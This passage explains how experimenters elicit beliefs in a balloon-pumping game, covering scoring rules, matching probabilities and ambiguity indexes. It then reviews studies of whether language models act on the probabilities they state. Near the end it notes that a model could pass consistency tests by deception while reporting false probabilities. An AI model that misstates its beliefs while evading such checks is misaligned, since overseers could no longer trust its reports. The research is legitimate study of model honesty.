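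A long list of choices is tedious, so experimenters often ask for the switching point directly and reward honest answers with a mechanism that Karni published in 2009. The player states a number, and the experimenter draws a random chance of winning between 0 and 100%. If the draw is higher than her number, she gets a ticket with that chance of winning. Otherwise she gets the balloon bet. Suppose Ann's true switching point is 66%, but she says 50%. If the draw is 58%, she gets a 58% ticket when she could have had a 66% bet. If she says 80% and the draw is 70%, she gets the 66% bet when she could have had a 70% ticket. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) explain in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* that the mechanism assumes only that the player has a probability for the event and prefers a higher chance of the larger prize.

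But people may not see why honesty is best. Hao and Houser (2011) compared two versions of the mechanism in groups that might include naive participants. In the "declarative" version, the player names a number. In the "clock" version, the stated chance rises until she is ready to switch to it. The clock version measured beliefs more accurately when enough participants were naive.

Matching would still give the wrong belief for Dora, because she enjoys money less after a burst. Tsakas's proxy questions would measure her belief better.

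### When players dislike unknown odds

Gina's best guess about the balloon is exactly right, and she values every dollar equally. But she hates relying on guesses, so she squares any probability she has to guess and uses stated probabilities unchanged. Few people dislike unknown odds this much, but the extreme case makes the problem easy to see.

With hidden odds, Gina does the same calculation as Cara, so she stops at 43. She moves to 64 after the announcement because she no longer has to guess the odds. Her matching probability for surviving 43 pumps is 66% squared, or 44%. None of this evidence distinguishes her from Cara, although Gina was never pessimistic.

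The experimenter can tell them apart by offering the opposite bet, which pays $10 if the balloon bursts within 43 pumps. Cara thinks this has a 56% chance and switches at 56%. Gina thinks it has a 34% chance but switches at 11%. Cara's two answers add up to 100%, as the probabilities of an event and its opposite should, while Gina's add up to only 55%. Pessimism about the balloon makes one bet less attractive and the other more attractive, whereas dislike of unknown odds makes both less attractive.

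A pair of opposite bets can miss another common attitude, *a-insensitivity*, which is the tendency to treat uncertain events too much like fifty-fifty chances. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* confirmed that people tend to do this, and found that those who did it more were less likely to own stocks or a private business. Suppose a player matches any guessed probability p with a ticket that wins with probability 10% + 0.8p. She would match a 66% belief with a 63% ticket and a 34% belief with a 37% ticket. These still add up to 100%, so the pair of bets doesn't reveal the distortion.

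Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, solve this by dividing the possibilities into three. For the balloon, the three events could be a burst at pumps 1–43, at pumps 44–85, and at pumps 86–128. The player gives matching probabilities for each event and for each pair of events, which makes six answers. If S is the average answer for the single events and P is the average for the pairs, the two indexes are

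aversion = 1 − P − S

insensitivity = 1 − 3(P − S).

Whatever a player believes, her probabilities for the three events add up to 100%, and her probabilities for the three pairs add up to 200%. If she has no attitude to ambiguity, then S is one third, P is two thirds and both indexes are zero. This holds for both Ann, who thinks the three events are almost equally likely, and Cara, who gives them 56%, 33% and 11%. The experimenter can calculate the indexes without knowing their beliefs. Gina has an aversion of about 0.44 and an insensitivity of zero. The player who leans towards fifty-fifty has an aversion of zero and an insensitivity of 0.2.

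Baillon and colleagues used the indexes to study decisions under time pressure. Hurried people became less sensitive to differences in likelihood but no more averse to ambiguity. That seems plausible, since they had less time to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the researchers took it as support for the indexes. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to other sets of events for which beliefs cancel out.

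Recovering the belief itself takes one more assumption. If a player's matching probabilities are a straight-line function of her beliefs, the two indexes determine the line, and

belief = [matching probability − (insensitivity − aversion)/2] / (1 − insensitivity).

This correction turns the fifty-fifty player's 63% back into 66%. It also turns Gina's 44% for the bet on 43 pumps into 66%, even though squaring is not linear. But for surviving 26 pumps it gives 86%, when her real guess is 80%. So the correction is safest for events about as likely as the ones used to calculate the indexes.

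Low totals can also come from distrust. A player who suspects that the experimenter will rig the balloon against whichever bet she holds will avoid both bets, just as Gina does. Sealing the burst point in an envelope before offering any bets should help.

### Paying for a stated probability

Researchers often just ask for a probability and pay for accuracy. The usual formula is the quadratic scoring rule, which Brier introduced in 1950 and de Finetti later invented independently, according to Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*. If a player reports a probability r that the balloon will survive, she gets

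- $100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if it survives
- $100 × [1 − r²] if it bursts.

A player who believes the probability is p expects to receive, on average,

$100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = p. So someone who cares only about the average payment does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

Ann cares about more than the average. Suppose the machine will pump 26 times, so she thinks the balloon has about an 80% chance of surviving. An honest report would bring her $96 if it survives and only $36 if it bursts. A lower report gives up a little in the likely case and gains more in the unlikely one. Since her utility is the square root of money, she maximises

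0.8 × √[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2 × √[1 − r²],

which peaks at about 0.74. That report pays $93 or $45. Changing the stakes doesn't help, because multiplying every payment by the same amount leaves her best report where it was. For surviving 43 pumps, she reports 62% instead of 66%. Ben and Cara honestly report 50% and 44%.

Probability weighting creates a worse problem. Wanda believes that the balloon has a 66% chance of surviving 43 pumps. If she reports more than 50%, she earns more if the balloon survives, but she gives survival a weight of only 44%. If she reports less than 50%, she earns more if it bursts, but she gives a burst a weight of only 11%. Because both weights are below 50%, she reports exactly 50% and collects $75 for certain. She would do this for any belief between 29% and 71%, so no one could recover her belief from her report.

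Kothiyal and colleagues show that experimenters can avoid this by making the same outcome always pay more. For example, adding $100 to the payment for survival makes survival pay more whatever Wanda reports. She then reports 44%, which is still not her belief, but a different belief would now produce a different report. An experimenter who knows that she squares probabilities can work out from this report that her belief is 66%.

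### Correcting the reports

To correct reports for attitudes to risk, the experimenter first has to measure those attitudes. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, do this by asking people to report probabilities they already know. If Ann reports 74% for a ticket with a stated 80% chance of winning, the experimenter can read her 74% for the balloon as 80%. This correction works whether utility or weighting caused the gap, as long as different known probabilities lead to different reports.

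The probabilities people report often don't match their beliefs. When Offerman and colleagues gave 93 people known probabilities ranging from 5% to 100%, 15.3% of the answers were exactly 50%, although that was the right answer only 5% of the time. A report of 50% could therefore reflect many different beliefs.

The correction also assumes that people distort known and unknown probabilities in the same way, which isn't true of Gina. The corrected number is the known probability that would have led to the same report, so it is a kind of matching probability and needs the same checks for ambiguity.

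Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, instead had 140 people choose between lotteries with stated odds and prizes from $0 to $100, then report probabilities, with payments over the same range. The lottery choices show how people feel about risk, and a statistical model uses this to infer which beliefs would have produced their reports. The two tasks can involve different people, provided everyone comes from the same population.

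About half of the 140 had a linear scoring rule, which pays $100 minus a dollar for each percentage point of error. Theorists dislike this rule because a risk-neutral player will report 0% or 100% unless she thinks the chances are exactly even. Someone with Ann's utility and an 80% belief would report 94% under the linear rule and 74% under the quadratic rule, so the experimenter can't reliably infer her belief from either report without knowing her utility.

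The beliefs that Andersen and colleagues recovered were very different from the ones they would have inferred by assuming risk neutrality. Their method also shows how uncertain a recovered belief is. If the lottery choices are consistent with a wide range of attitudes to risk, a report of 67% is consistent with a wide range of beliefs. The recovered belief also depends on the theory of choice in the model. If people weight probabilities and the model leaves weighting out, the estimated beliefs will include some of the effect of weighting.

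### Paying in chances of a prize

Another approach is to choose payments that make attitudes to risk irrelevant. Sandroni and Shmaya describe how to do this with any scoring rule that has bounded payments. The experimenter pays the player in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in dollars. Where the quadratic rule would have paid Ann $96, she gets a 96% chance of the prize.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, developed this version of the quadratic rule. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the player wins if her squared error is smaller. Her overall chance of winning is

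1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

so honesty maximises it. The curve of her utility doesn't matter because there is only one prize to win. Weighting doesn't matter either if she combines the chances correctly and then weights the total, because a higher total always gets a higher weight. Ann and Wanda should therefore both report 66%.

Hossain and Okui tested this with 153 students in Japan. The students knew how many balls of each colour were in an urn and reported the probability of drawing a given colour, once for money and once for a chance of winning a prize. Their reports were closer to the true probability when the reward was a chance of winning the prize. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, used the two rules with different people and got the same result. However, Hossain and Okui also cite a 1999 experiment in which people acted less risk-neutral when paid in lottery tickets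 than when paid in money.

The strongest evidence against the method comes from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. Everyone learned that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning an $8 prize, but only some could see how each report would change their chances. Since the students knew the right answer, any other report was either a mistake or deliberate.

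| What the students saw | Wrong reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|
| No numbers about the payment | 20.3% |
| Chances of winning for each report, plus a calculator to combine them | 39.8% |
| Chances of winning for each report | 52.8% |

Showing people exactly how the rule rewarded honesty made them much less honest. When students saw the chances without a calculator, most of the wrong reports fell between the true probability and 50%. In another group of 60, who learned their chances of winning only after each round, wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, which used the original data, confirmed the pull towards 50%.

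Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the misreporting, since they didn't predict who misreported. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80%, and reports that, has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This can look attractive because she gains 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and loses only 5 if it is red, while her overall chance of winning falls by just one point. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the pairs of chances without mentioning beliefs, and most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

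They then repeated an experiment on gender and competition and showed that the bias can change a study's conclusion. When participants were given no numbers about the payment, men were 15 percentage points more confident that they had come first than women who performed equally well. When participants were given the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

The same bias would be especially unhelpful in the balloon game, because it would push both Ann's 66% and Cara's 44% towards Ben's 50%. Hiding the payment details would reduce the bias, but a player who doesn't know how her report affects her pay would need some other reason to be honest, and Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable relying on that.

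They suggest asking coarser questions with clearer rewards. An experimenter who only wants to tell Ann from the pessimists could offer one choice between the balloon bet and a 57% ticket. Ann should take the balloon bet, and Ben and Cara should take the ticket. If Ann chooses wrongly, her chance of winning falls by 9 percentage points. Misreporting her belief by 9 points under Hossain and Okui's rule would lower that chance by less than one point.

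Paying people to report their beliefs accurately may not always be worthwhile. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which payment improved reports. But the research blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which theoretically sound payment methods didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

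### When one payment insures another

All these methods can go wrong if the player's earnings already depend on the balloon. Suppose Ann will collect $2.15 if the balloon survives 43 pumps. The experimenter asks her for the probability that this balloon will survive, and rewards her answer using Hossain and Okui's rule with a $2 prize.

Winning the prize after a burst would take Ann from nothing to $2, which adds 1.41 units of utility. Winning it after the balloon survives would take her from $2.15 to $4.15, which adds only 0.57. She therefore wants to win the prize when the balloon bursts, and reports a lower chance of survival to make that more likely. Her reported odds are her true odds multiplied by 0.57/1.41:

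(85/43) × (0.57/1.41) = 0.80,

which is a probability of 44%. That is exactly what Cara would report. Ann's matching probability would also fall to 44%, for the same reason. An experimenter who asked players about the balloons they were playing for could easily conclude that Ann was a pessimist, when in fact she was using the question as insurance.

Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can avoid it unless the experimenter knows the player's utility function completely. Some researchers have kept the payments for reports too small to be useful as insurance. Andersen and colleagues mention two experiments in which players started with 10 cents to cover the penalties for inaccurate reports. But a player who can lose only a few cents has little reason to think hard about her answer.

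A better solution is to ask about a separate balloon and pay for only one randomly chosen decision in the whole experiment. Ann then never collects both the pot and the prize, so she can't use one to insure against losing the other. This assumes players treat each decision as if it were the only one, which they may not do if they think about the experiment as a whole.

Asking about beliefs can also change how people play. Andersen and colleagues list three experiments that tested whether stating beliefs makes players think more strategically. In the balloon game, the questions can give away information. Ben is sure that no balloon survives 86 pumps. If the experimenter offers him a prize for a burst between pumps 86 and 128, he may start to suspect that some balloons last that long. Asking the questions after the first round keeps them from affecting that round. To find out whether they affect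 later rounds, the experimenter can skip them for a random half of the players.

### A combined experiment

No single method separates all of these players, but they work well together. A session might have four stages:

1. Players type targets for ten balloons without knowing the odds. They don't see the results until the end of the session, so their beliefs have no reason to change between this stage and the next.
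2. A machine pumps a separate balloon, and players give matching probabilities for the three ranges of burst points (1–43, 44–85 and 86–128) and for each pair of ranges. The prize is always $10.
3. The experimenter announces the true odds and shows a table of survival chances. Players type targets for ten more balloons.
4. Players type targets for a final ten balloons with the same known odds, but now a burst pays $1.

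At the end, the experimenter draws one decision at random and pays for that. The last stage uses the consolation prize to tell curved utility from probability weighting, which is easier once everyone knows the odds. The players would respond as follows, if they believed the announcement and made no mistakes:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Wanda | Gina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with hidden odds | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
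| Matching probability, survives 43 pumps | 66% | 50% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Matching probability, bursts within 43 pumps | 34% | 50% | 56% | 34% | 11% |
| Matching probability, survives 85 pumps | 34% | 1% | 11% | 34% | 11% |
| Stop with stated odds | 43 | 64 | 64 | 43 | 64 |
| Stop with stated odds and $1 for a burst | 67 | 74 | 74 | 56 | 74 |

Each player has a different column. Ann and Wanda differ only in the last row, and Cara and Gina only in the bet on an early burst. Emma isn't in the table, but she would give the same matching probabilities as Ann and Wanda and would stop at 53 in the last stage. That is very close to Wanda's 56, so telling Emma and Wanda apart would take another prize or many more balloons.

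Real players are less consistent than this. Suppose a player's targets typically vary by about 15 pumps from one balloon to the next. The standard error would then be nearly 5 pumps for her average over ten balloons, and nearly 7 for the change between two stages. A move from 43 to 64 would be easy to detect, but the difference between Ann's 67 and the risk-neutral players' 74 would not be. The experimenter would therefore do better to compare how far each player moved when the $1 prize appeared. Ann moves by 24 pumps, Wanda by 13 and the others by 10.

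Many people probably combine pessimism with a dislike of risk. The experiment can measure both, but there is no single correct way to divide their combined effect between them. A player with Cara's beliefs and Ann's utility would stop at 26 pumps, which is at the low end of the usual range of scores. Learning the true odds would move her to 43, and losing her dislike of risk would then move her to 64. In that order, pessimism accounts for 17 of the 38 missing pumps and risk aversion for 21. If she lost her dislike of risk first, the two amounts would be swapped.

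## Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

An experimenter can ask a language model how likely a balloon is to survive 43 pumps, then let it play and see where it stops. Money usually gives people a reason to answer such a question carefully, but we can't assume that it does the same for a model. Asking people about their beliefs may also change how they play. Models have a great advantage here, because a model can state a probability in one context and choose an action in another, with no trace of the earlier question.

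### What a promise of payment does

Scoring rules only work on someone who wants the payment, and promising a model payment in the prompt seems to do little. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), an offer of money raised the self-reported motivation of a small model, Mistral 7B, from 81.0 to 85.0, but its performance score fell from 5.11 to 5.01. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that restating an incentive in the prompt didn't change behaviour in any of four tasks, although changing a task's actual payoffs could.

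*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested rewards other than money. Seven models wrote essays, translations and other texts after reading that success would bring about an outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. Blind judges then compared the work each model did for an outcome it preferred with the work it did for another. The preferred outcomes did not work as incentives.

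Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the effect of a scoring rule. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a disease, with and without telling them that squared error would determine the score. For GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning effort, and for DeepSeek R1, the answers differed between the two prompts about as much as between repeats of the same prompt. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed much more. We'd expect stable answers from a model that was already reporting its belief, but also from one that ignored the rule.

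A payoff in a prompt can still work as an instruction. If told to earn as much as possible on average, a capable model may calculate that 64 pumps is best and stop there, whether or not it values five cents. The experimenter then learns how well the model follows a payoff rule. A developer could instead reward accurate probabilities during training, but that would change the model the experimenter wanted to measure.

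Fresh contexts also let researchers measure how random a model's choices are. They can give the model the same decision 100 times without it remembering earlier runs, and if it pumps on 70 of them, its choice probability is about 70%. People would remember the earlier trials, so researchers who study them usually have to assume a rule for choice probabilities, such as softmax.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

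The simplest check is to ask a model for a forecast and then offer it a bet on that forecast. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, did this with seven models and 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In the betting prompt, the model had $100, saw a market probability, and was instructed to maximise either its average wealth or the average logarithm of its wealth.

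If the model's probability p is above the market's probability q, the model must bet a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of its money on Yes to meet the logarithmic goal. A model that gives 55.4% when the market's probability is 45.4% should therefore bet 0.1/0.546 of its $100, or about $18.30.

A bettor's attitude to risk mostly affects how much they should bet, not which side they should take. At these prices, a bet on Yes makes money on average only if p is above q. A cautious bettor would bet less, or nothing, but would have no reason to take the other side. The main exception is a bettor who overweights small probabilities and so might bet on an unlikely outcome even at a price that loses money on average.

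The models often bet against their own forecasts. None bet in the direction of its forecast more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against theirs in a majority of cases. Random error alone can't explain those majorities, since a model that chose sides at random would match its forecast about half the time. Each model also chose similar sides under the two goals, with a correlation of about 85–90%. Something systematic therefore influenced the bets, perhaps a simple habit of favouring No.

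Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin when the market put heads at 25%, so they could do the arithmetic. The coin prompt wrongly gave $13.30 as the right bet on No for someone who thinks heads has a 15% chance, when the formula gives $40. With a real question, the model has to estimate the probability again in the betting prompt, where it also sees the market's number. Moving its earlier estimate part of the way towards that number wouldn't change which side it should bet on, but estimating from scratch could.

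Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they kept the answers they were more confident in. A score of 1 means that the model kept its answers more often whenever its confidence was higher, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o scored 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.04. GPT-4o was among the most consistent models when challenged but was poor at betting on its own forecasts, so a model that acts on its confidence in one setting may not do so in another.

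Good calibration, meaning that confidence closely matches the share of answers that are right, also doesn't guarantee that models act on the probabilities they state. The models' stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.43 for confidence calculated from the probabilities of the words "true" and "false" in their output. Yet the stated probabilities were less consistent with the models' actions than the calculated confidence was. Pal and colleagues find it plausible that the questions failed to bring out the beliefs behind those actions, or that the models had no fixed beliefs.

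Models do better in some simple decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts that paid $1 for solving a coding task and cost $1 for failing it. The models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates.

### Two tests that need no utility function

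Pal and colleagues had to tell the models what to maximise, so a model that ignored that goal would appear to ignore its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues' two tests work regardless of the model's goal.

Suppose a model reads descriptions of many balloons and gives each of 200 balloons a 70% chance of surviving the next pump. In separate contexts, it chooses to pump 100 of these and collect on the other 100. A machine then pumps all 200 once to see which survive. If the 70% reflected all the information the model had about each balloon, the model couldn't have chosen the sturdier ones to pump, so about the same number should survive in each group. If 80 survive in the group it chose to pump and 60 in the other, its choices used information that the 70% left out.

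The 70% doesn't have to be accurate. If only half of each group survived, the model would be overconfident but would still pass. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter either. A risk-averse model might pump only 20 of the 200, but it still couldn't pick out the sturdy ones. Yamin and colleagues prove that the same holds for models that weight probabilities or are loss-averse, as long as the evidence affects their choices only through their beliefs.

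The other test is whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With only two actions, the model should pump more often when it states a higher probability that the balloon will survive. With three, the expected pattern is less obvious. A doctor who can diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer may defer most often when the probability of disease is in the middle of the range, so deferrals should become more common and then less common as that probability rises.

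To handle this, Yamin and colleagues assume that the model behaves as if it chose its action shares, q, to make

Σ q(a) × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

as large as possible. The cost C allows for randomness and habit, and one choice of C gives softmax. Write d(a) for how much better action a turns out when the patient has the disease than when she doesn't. The expected utility of a is then a constant plus p × d(a), where p is the probability of disease.

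Now compare the shares q that the model chooses at probability p with the shares q′ that it chooses at a higher probability p′. At p, it does at least as well with q as with q′, and at p′ it does at least as well with q′ as with q. Adding these two inequalities cancels the costs and the constants, and leaves

(p′ − p) × Σ [q′(a) − q(a)] × d(a) ≥ 0.

The average of d(a) over the model's choices can't fall as the stated probability rises. The experimenter doesn't know d, but a computer can search for values that fit. Suppose that when a model states a 10% chance of disease, it rules the disease out 90% of the time and defers 10% of the time. At 50%, it rules the disease out 20% of the time, defers 60% of the time and diagnoses it 20% of the time. At 90%, it defers 10% of the time and diagnoses the disease 90% of the time. If d is 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, the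 averages are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so the model passes the test. If no values of d keep the average from falling, nobody with the stated beliefs would choose that way, whatever their utility.

### What the tests have to assume, and what they miss

Both tests require utility to depend only on the action and the outcome, not directly on the evidence. Without this restriction, we could explain any behaviour by assigning the model a preference for pumping exactly the balloons it pumps. Armstrong and Mindermann warned about this kind of empty explanation.

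The restriction can misclassify a preference as a belief. Suppose a model has a preference for pumping red balloons, and red balloons happen to be sturdier than others to which it gives the same probability. Its choices will then predict survival, and it will fail the first test just as it would if it had concealed a belief that red balloons are sturdier. Yamin and colleagues accept this because the data could not distinguish a preference for red that tracks survival from a belief that red balloons survive. But a developer who wants to fix the model might need to know which it is.

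A model can also fail without hiding anything. If it acts on 60% for one balloon and 80% for another but rounds both to 70% when asked, its actions will contain information that its report lacks.

Passing both tests does not prove that a model believes the probabilities it states. A model that acts at random and states random probabilities passes the first test, because its actions carry no information about the balloons. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, a near-rational agent who held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. They describe this as closer to failing to disprove the model's stated beliefs than to proving them, and a sophisticated model could pass by deception.

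In the balloon game, a model can pass both tests while reporting false probabilities. Suppose it acts on Ann's probabilities but reports their squares, which are Cara's. Every balloon that Ann would give 66% is now reported as 44%. Squaring doesn't change which balloons share a report or how they are ordered, so the model still passes. An experimenter who believed the 44% would mistake Ann for a pessimist. The tests can show that a reported belief leaves something out or that actions move in the opposite direction, but they can't show that the reported number is right.

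### Four models and four diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatrics expert had built, one for children with a fever and one for crying. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times, and a language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 pairings of model and task failed the first test, since the action always carried some information about the true diagnosis beyond the stated probability. To see how much, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then gave it the action as well. The table shows how much this reduced its squared error:

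| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the gaps are small for the strongest models. That seems right on average, and in half of the 16 pairings the improvement wasn't clearly above zero. But for heart disease, two of the three stronger entries did worse than Llama. A hospital could not safely assume that a model's stated risk of heart disease includes all the information behind its recommendation. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match real frequencies didn't remove the failures, which makes sense because rescaling a number doesn't add information to it.

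The models did better on the other test. In nine pairings, choices shifted strictly in one direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the data were consistent with choices that stayed flat in places but never reversed. The one clear violation was Llama on fever. Llama also had the strongest result, on crying, even though its actions there revealed a lot that its stated probabilities didn't, so a model can respond strongly to the probability it states while also responding to something else.

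Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The chance that a patient has a disease should equal the average of her chances with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models' answers broke this rule by much more than those of a statistical program trained on the real data, and no model was consistently the best. This would be a problem for Tsakas's proxy method, which relies on answers that follow this rule.

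### One belief behind sixteen answers

A single report may be rounded or slightly off, so it makes sense to ask many questions and look for the belief that best explains all the answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains, with 16 prompts per case. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

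Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against the player.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has one degree of belief, z, for each case. Its stated probability varies around z, and for each decision prompt

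log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z).

The model acts half the time when the log-odds of z equal −α/β. For example, if α is 2.2 and β is 2, this happens when z is 25%. With the same α and β, the model would act 10% of the time when z is 10% and 80% of the time when z is 40%. A larger β would make this increase steeper.

They fitted these parameters for each model on one set of cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by how often two cases were ranked in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

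A flexible enough formula can fit almost anything, so the harder tests are more convincing. Smolin and Wilder also predicted decisions when the fit had not included the domain, the style of wording, or both. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate. Adding a second hidden number, which might have captured a general readiness to act, didn't improve them.

For the best models, asking for one numerical probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. With the estimated z, violations in Yamin and colleagues' first test were also small, averaging below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. But they were small partly because Smolin and Wilder had used the decisions themselves to estimate z.

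### Thresholds that move with the wording

A belief can predict a model's decisions well even if the model acts at the wrong probability. Smolin and Wilder therefore wrote 12 of the decision prompts as four sets of three. In one set, the prompts for kidney disease were:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Failing to screen a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
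- A bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

Anyone who cares only about the average result should use 20% as the threshold for acting in all three cases, since 4 × 20% equals 1 × 80%. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Weaker models acted at different values of z depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models with plotted thresholds, came closest to the instructed values, and wording had little effect on its thresholds.

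Smolin and Wilder note that extra caution about bets could be risk aversion. Their design can partly test this, because the rule about a 20% probability leaves no room for preferences. If a model starts acting at 30% under both the rule and the bet, its stated probabilities may be too high, or it may be misapplying the rule. If it starts acting at 20% under the rule and 30% under the bet, risk aversion becomes a better explanation, although the word "bet" might also make it more cautious. The comparison is necessary because the scale of z comes from the model's own stated probabilities, so a model that consistently overstated them would appear to have higher thresholds everywhere.

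GPT-4o can depart far from an explicit rule about when to act on its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told it to answer a question only if its confidence was above a given threshold and otherwise to ask for help. They measured its confidence beforehand from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. With a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o asked for help about half the time even when its measured confidence was 80%. An experimenter who saw only the requests for help might conclude that it had little confidence in its answers.

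Stronger models have evidently closed much of the gap between what they state and what they do. Even the strongest models in Pal and colleagues' experiment often bet against their own forecasts, while GPT-5.6 Terra mostly acted near the right threshold for both bets and rules. But the two experiments aren't equivalent, because Smolin and Wilder's models had no market price to consider and didn't have to decide how much to stake. Their lowest threshold was 5%, whereas a risk-neutral balloon player deciding whether to make the 43rd pump needs to know whether the chance of a burst is above 2.3%. A model could do well on all of their prompts and still be too imprecise for that decision.

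### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Current models usually write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may differ from run to run. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this variation matters with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

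Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it started with. In a balloon game, the model might focus on how many pumps the balloon has survived in one run and on how large it has become in another, and it could then reach different probabilities and stop at different points.

Smolin and Wilder then generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers predicted other answers given after the same piece of reasoning better than they predicted answers given after a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers given after a different piece still had some predictive value, so the beliefs were partly shared across pieces of reasoning.

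Asking for the probability and the action in separate contexts stops the stated probability from influencing the action, but it also lets the model reach a different belief each time. A model could act on its belief in every run and still fail Yamin and colleagues' first test, because the belief it stated came from another run. This could also explain some of the bets that went against forecasts in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

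Branching keeps a model's stated probability and its action from influencing each other. An experimenter can let the model reason about the balloon once, copy that reasoning into two contexts, and ask for the probability in one and the action in the other. Both answers then start from the same reasoning, which shouldn't include a number or a decision because the model could just repeat it.

### Confidence as readiness to act

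A model's stated probability could closely match its action because the stated number already includes the model's inclination to act. A close match is therefore not necessarily a good sign, although it has been treated as one so far.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence influences what models do. They identified a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 27B that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions when they pushed confidence down and 7% when they pushed it up. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters caused the change. However, they had chosen the confident examples by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in declining, so the pattern may have included some willingness to answer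 as well as belief about what was true.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence before learning that they could either commit to the answer, so that a user would see it, or withdraw it. Across four models and two sets of questions, stated confidence usually predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference was 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence calculated from the probabilities of the possible answers, the difference was only about 0.02.

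A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely a belief about the truth. If the model committed whenever its stated confidence was high enough, stated confidence would predict the decision well even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with calculated confidence. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, but barely predicted whether its answer was right. He concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit.

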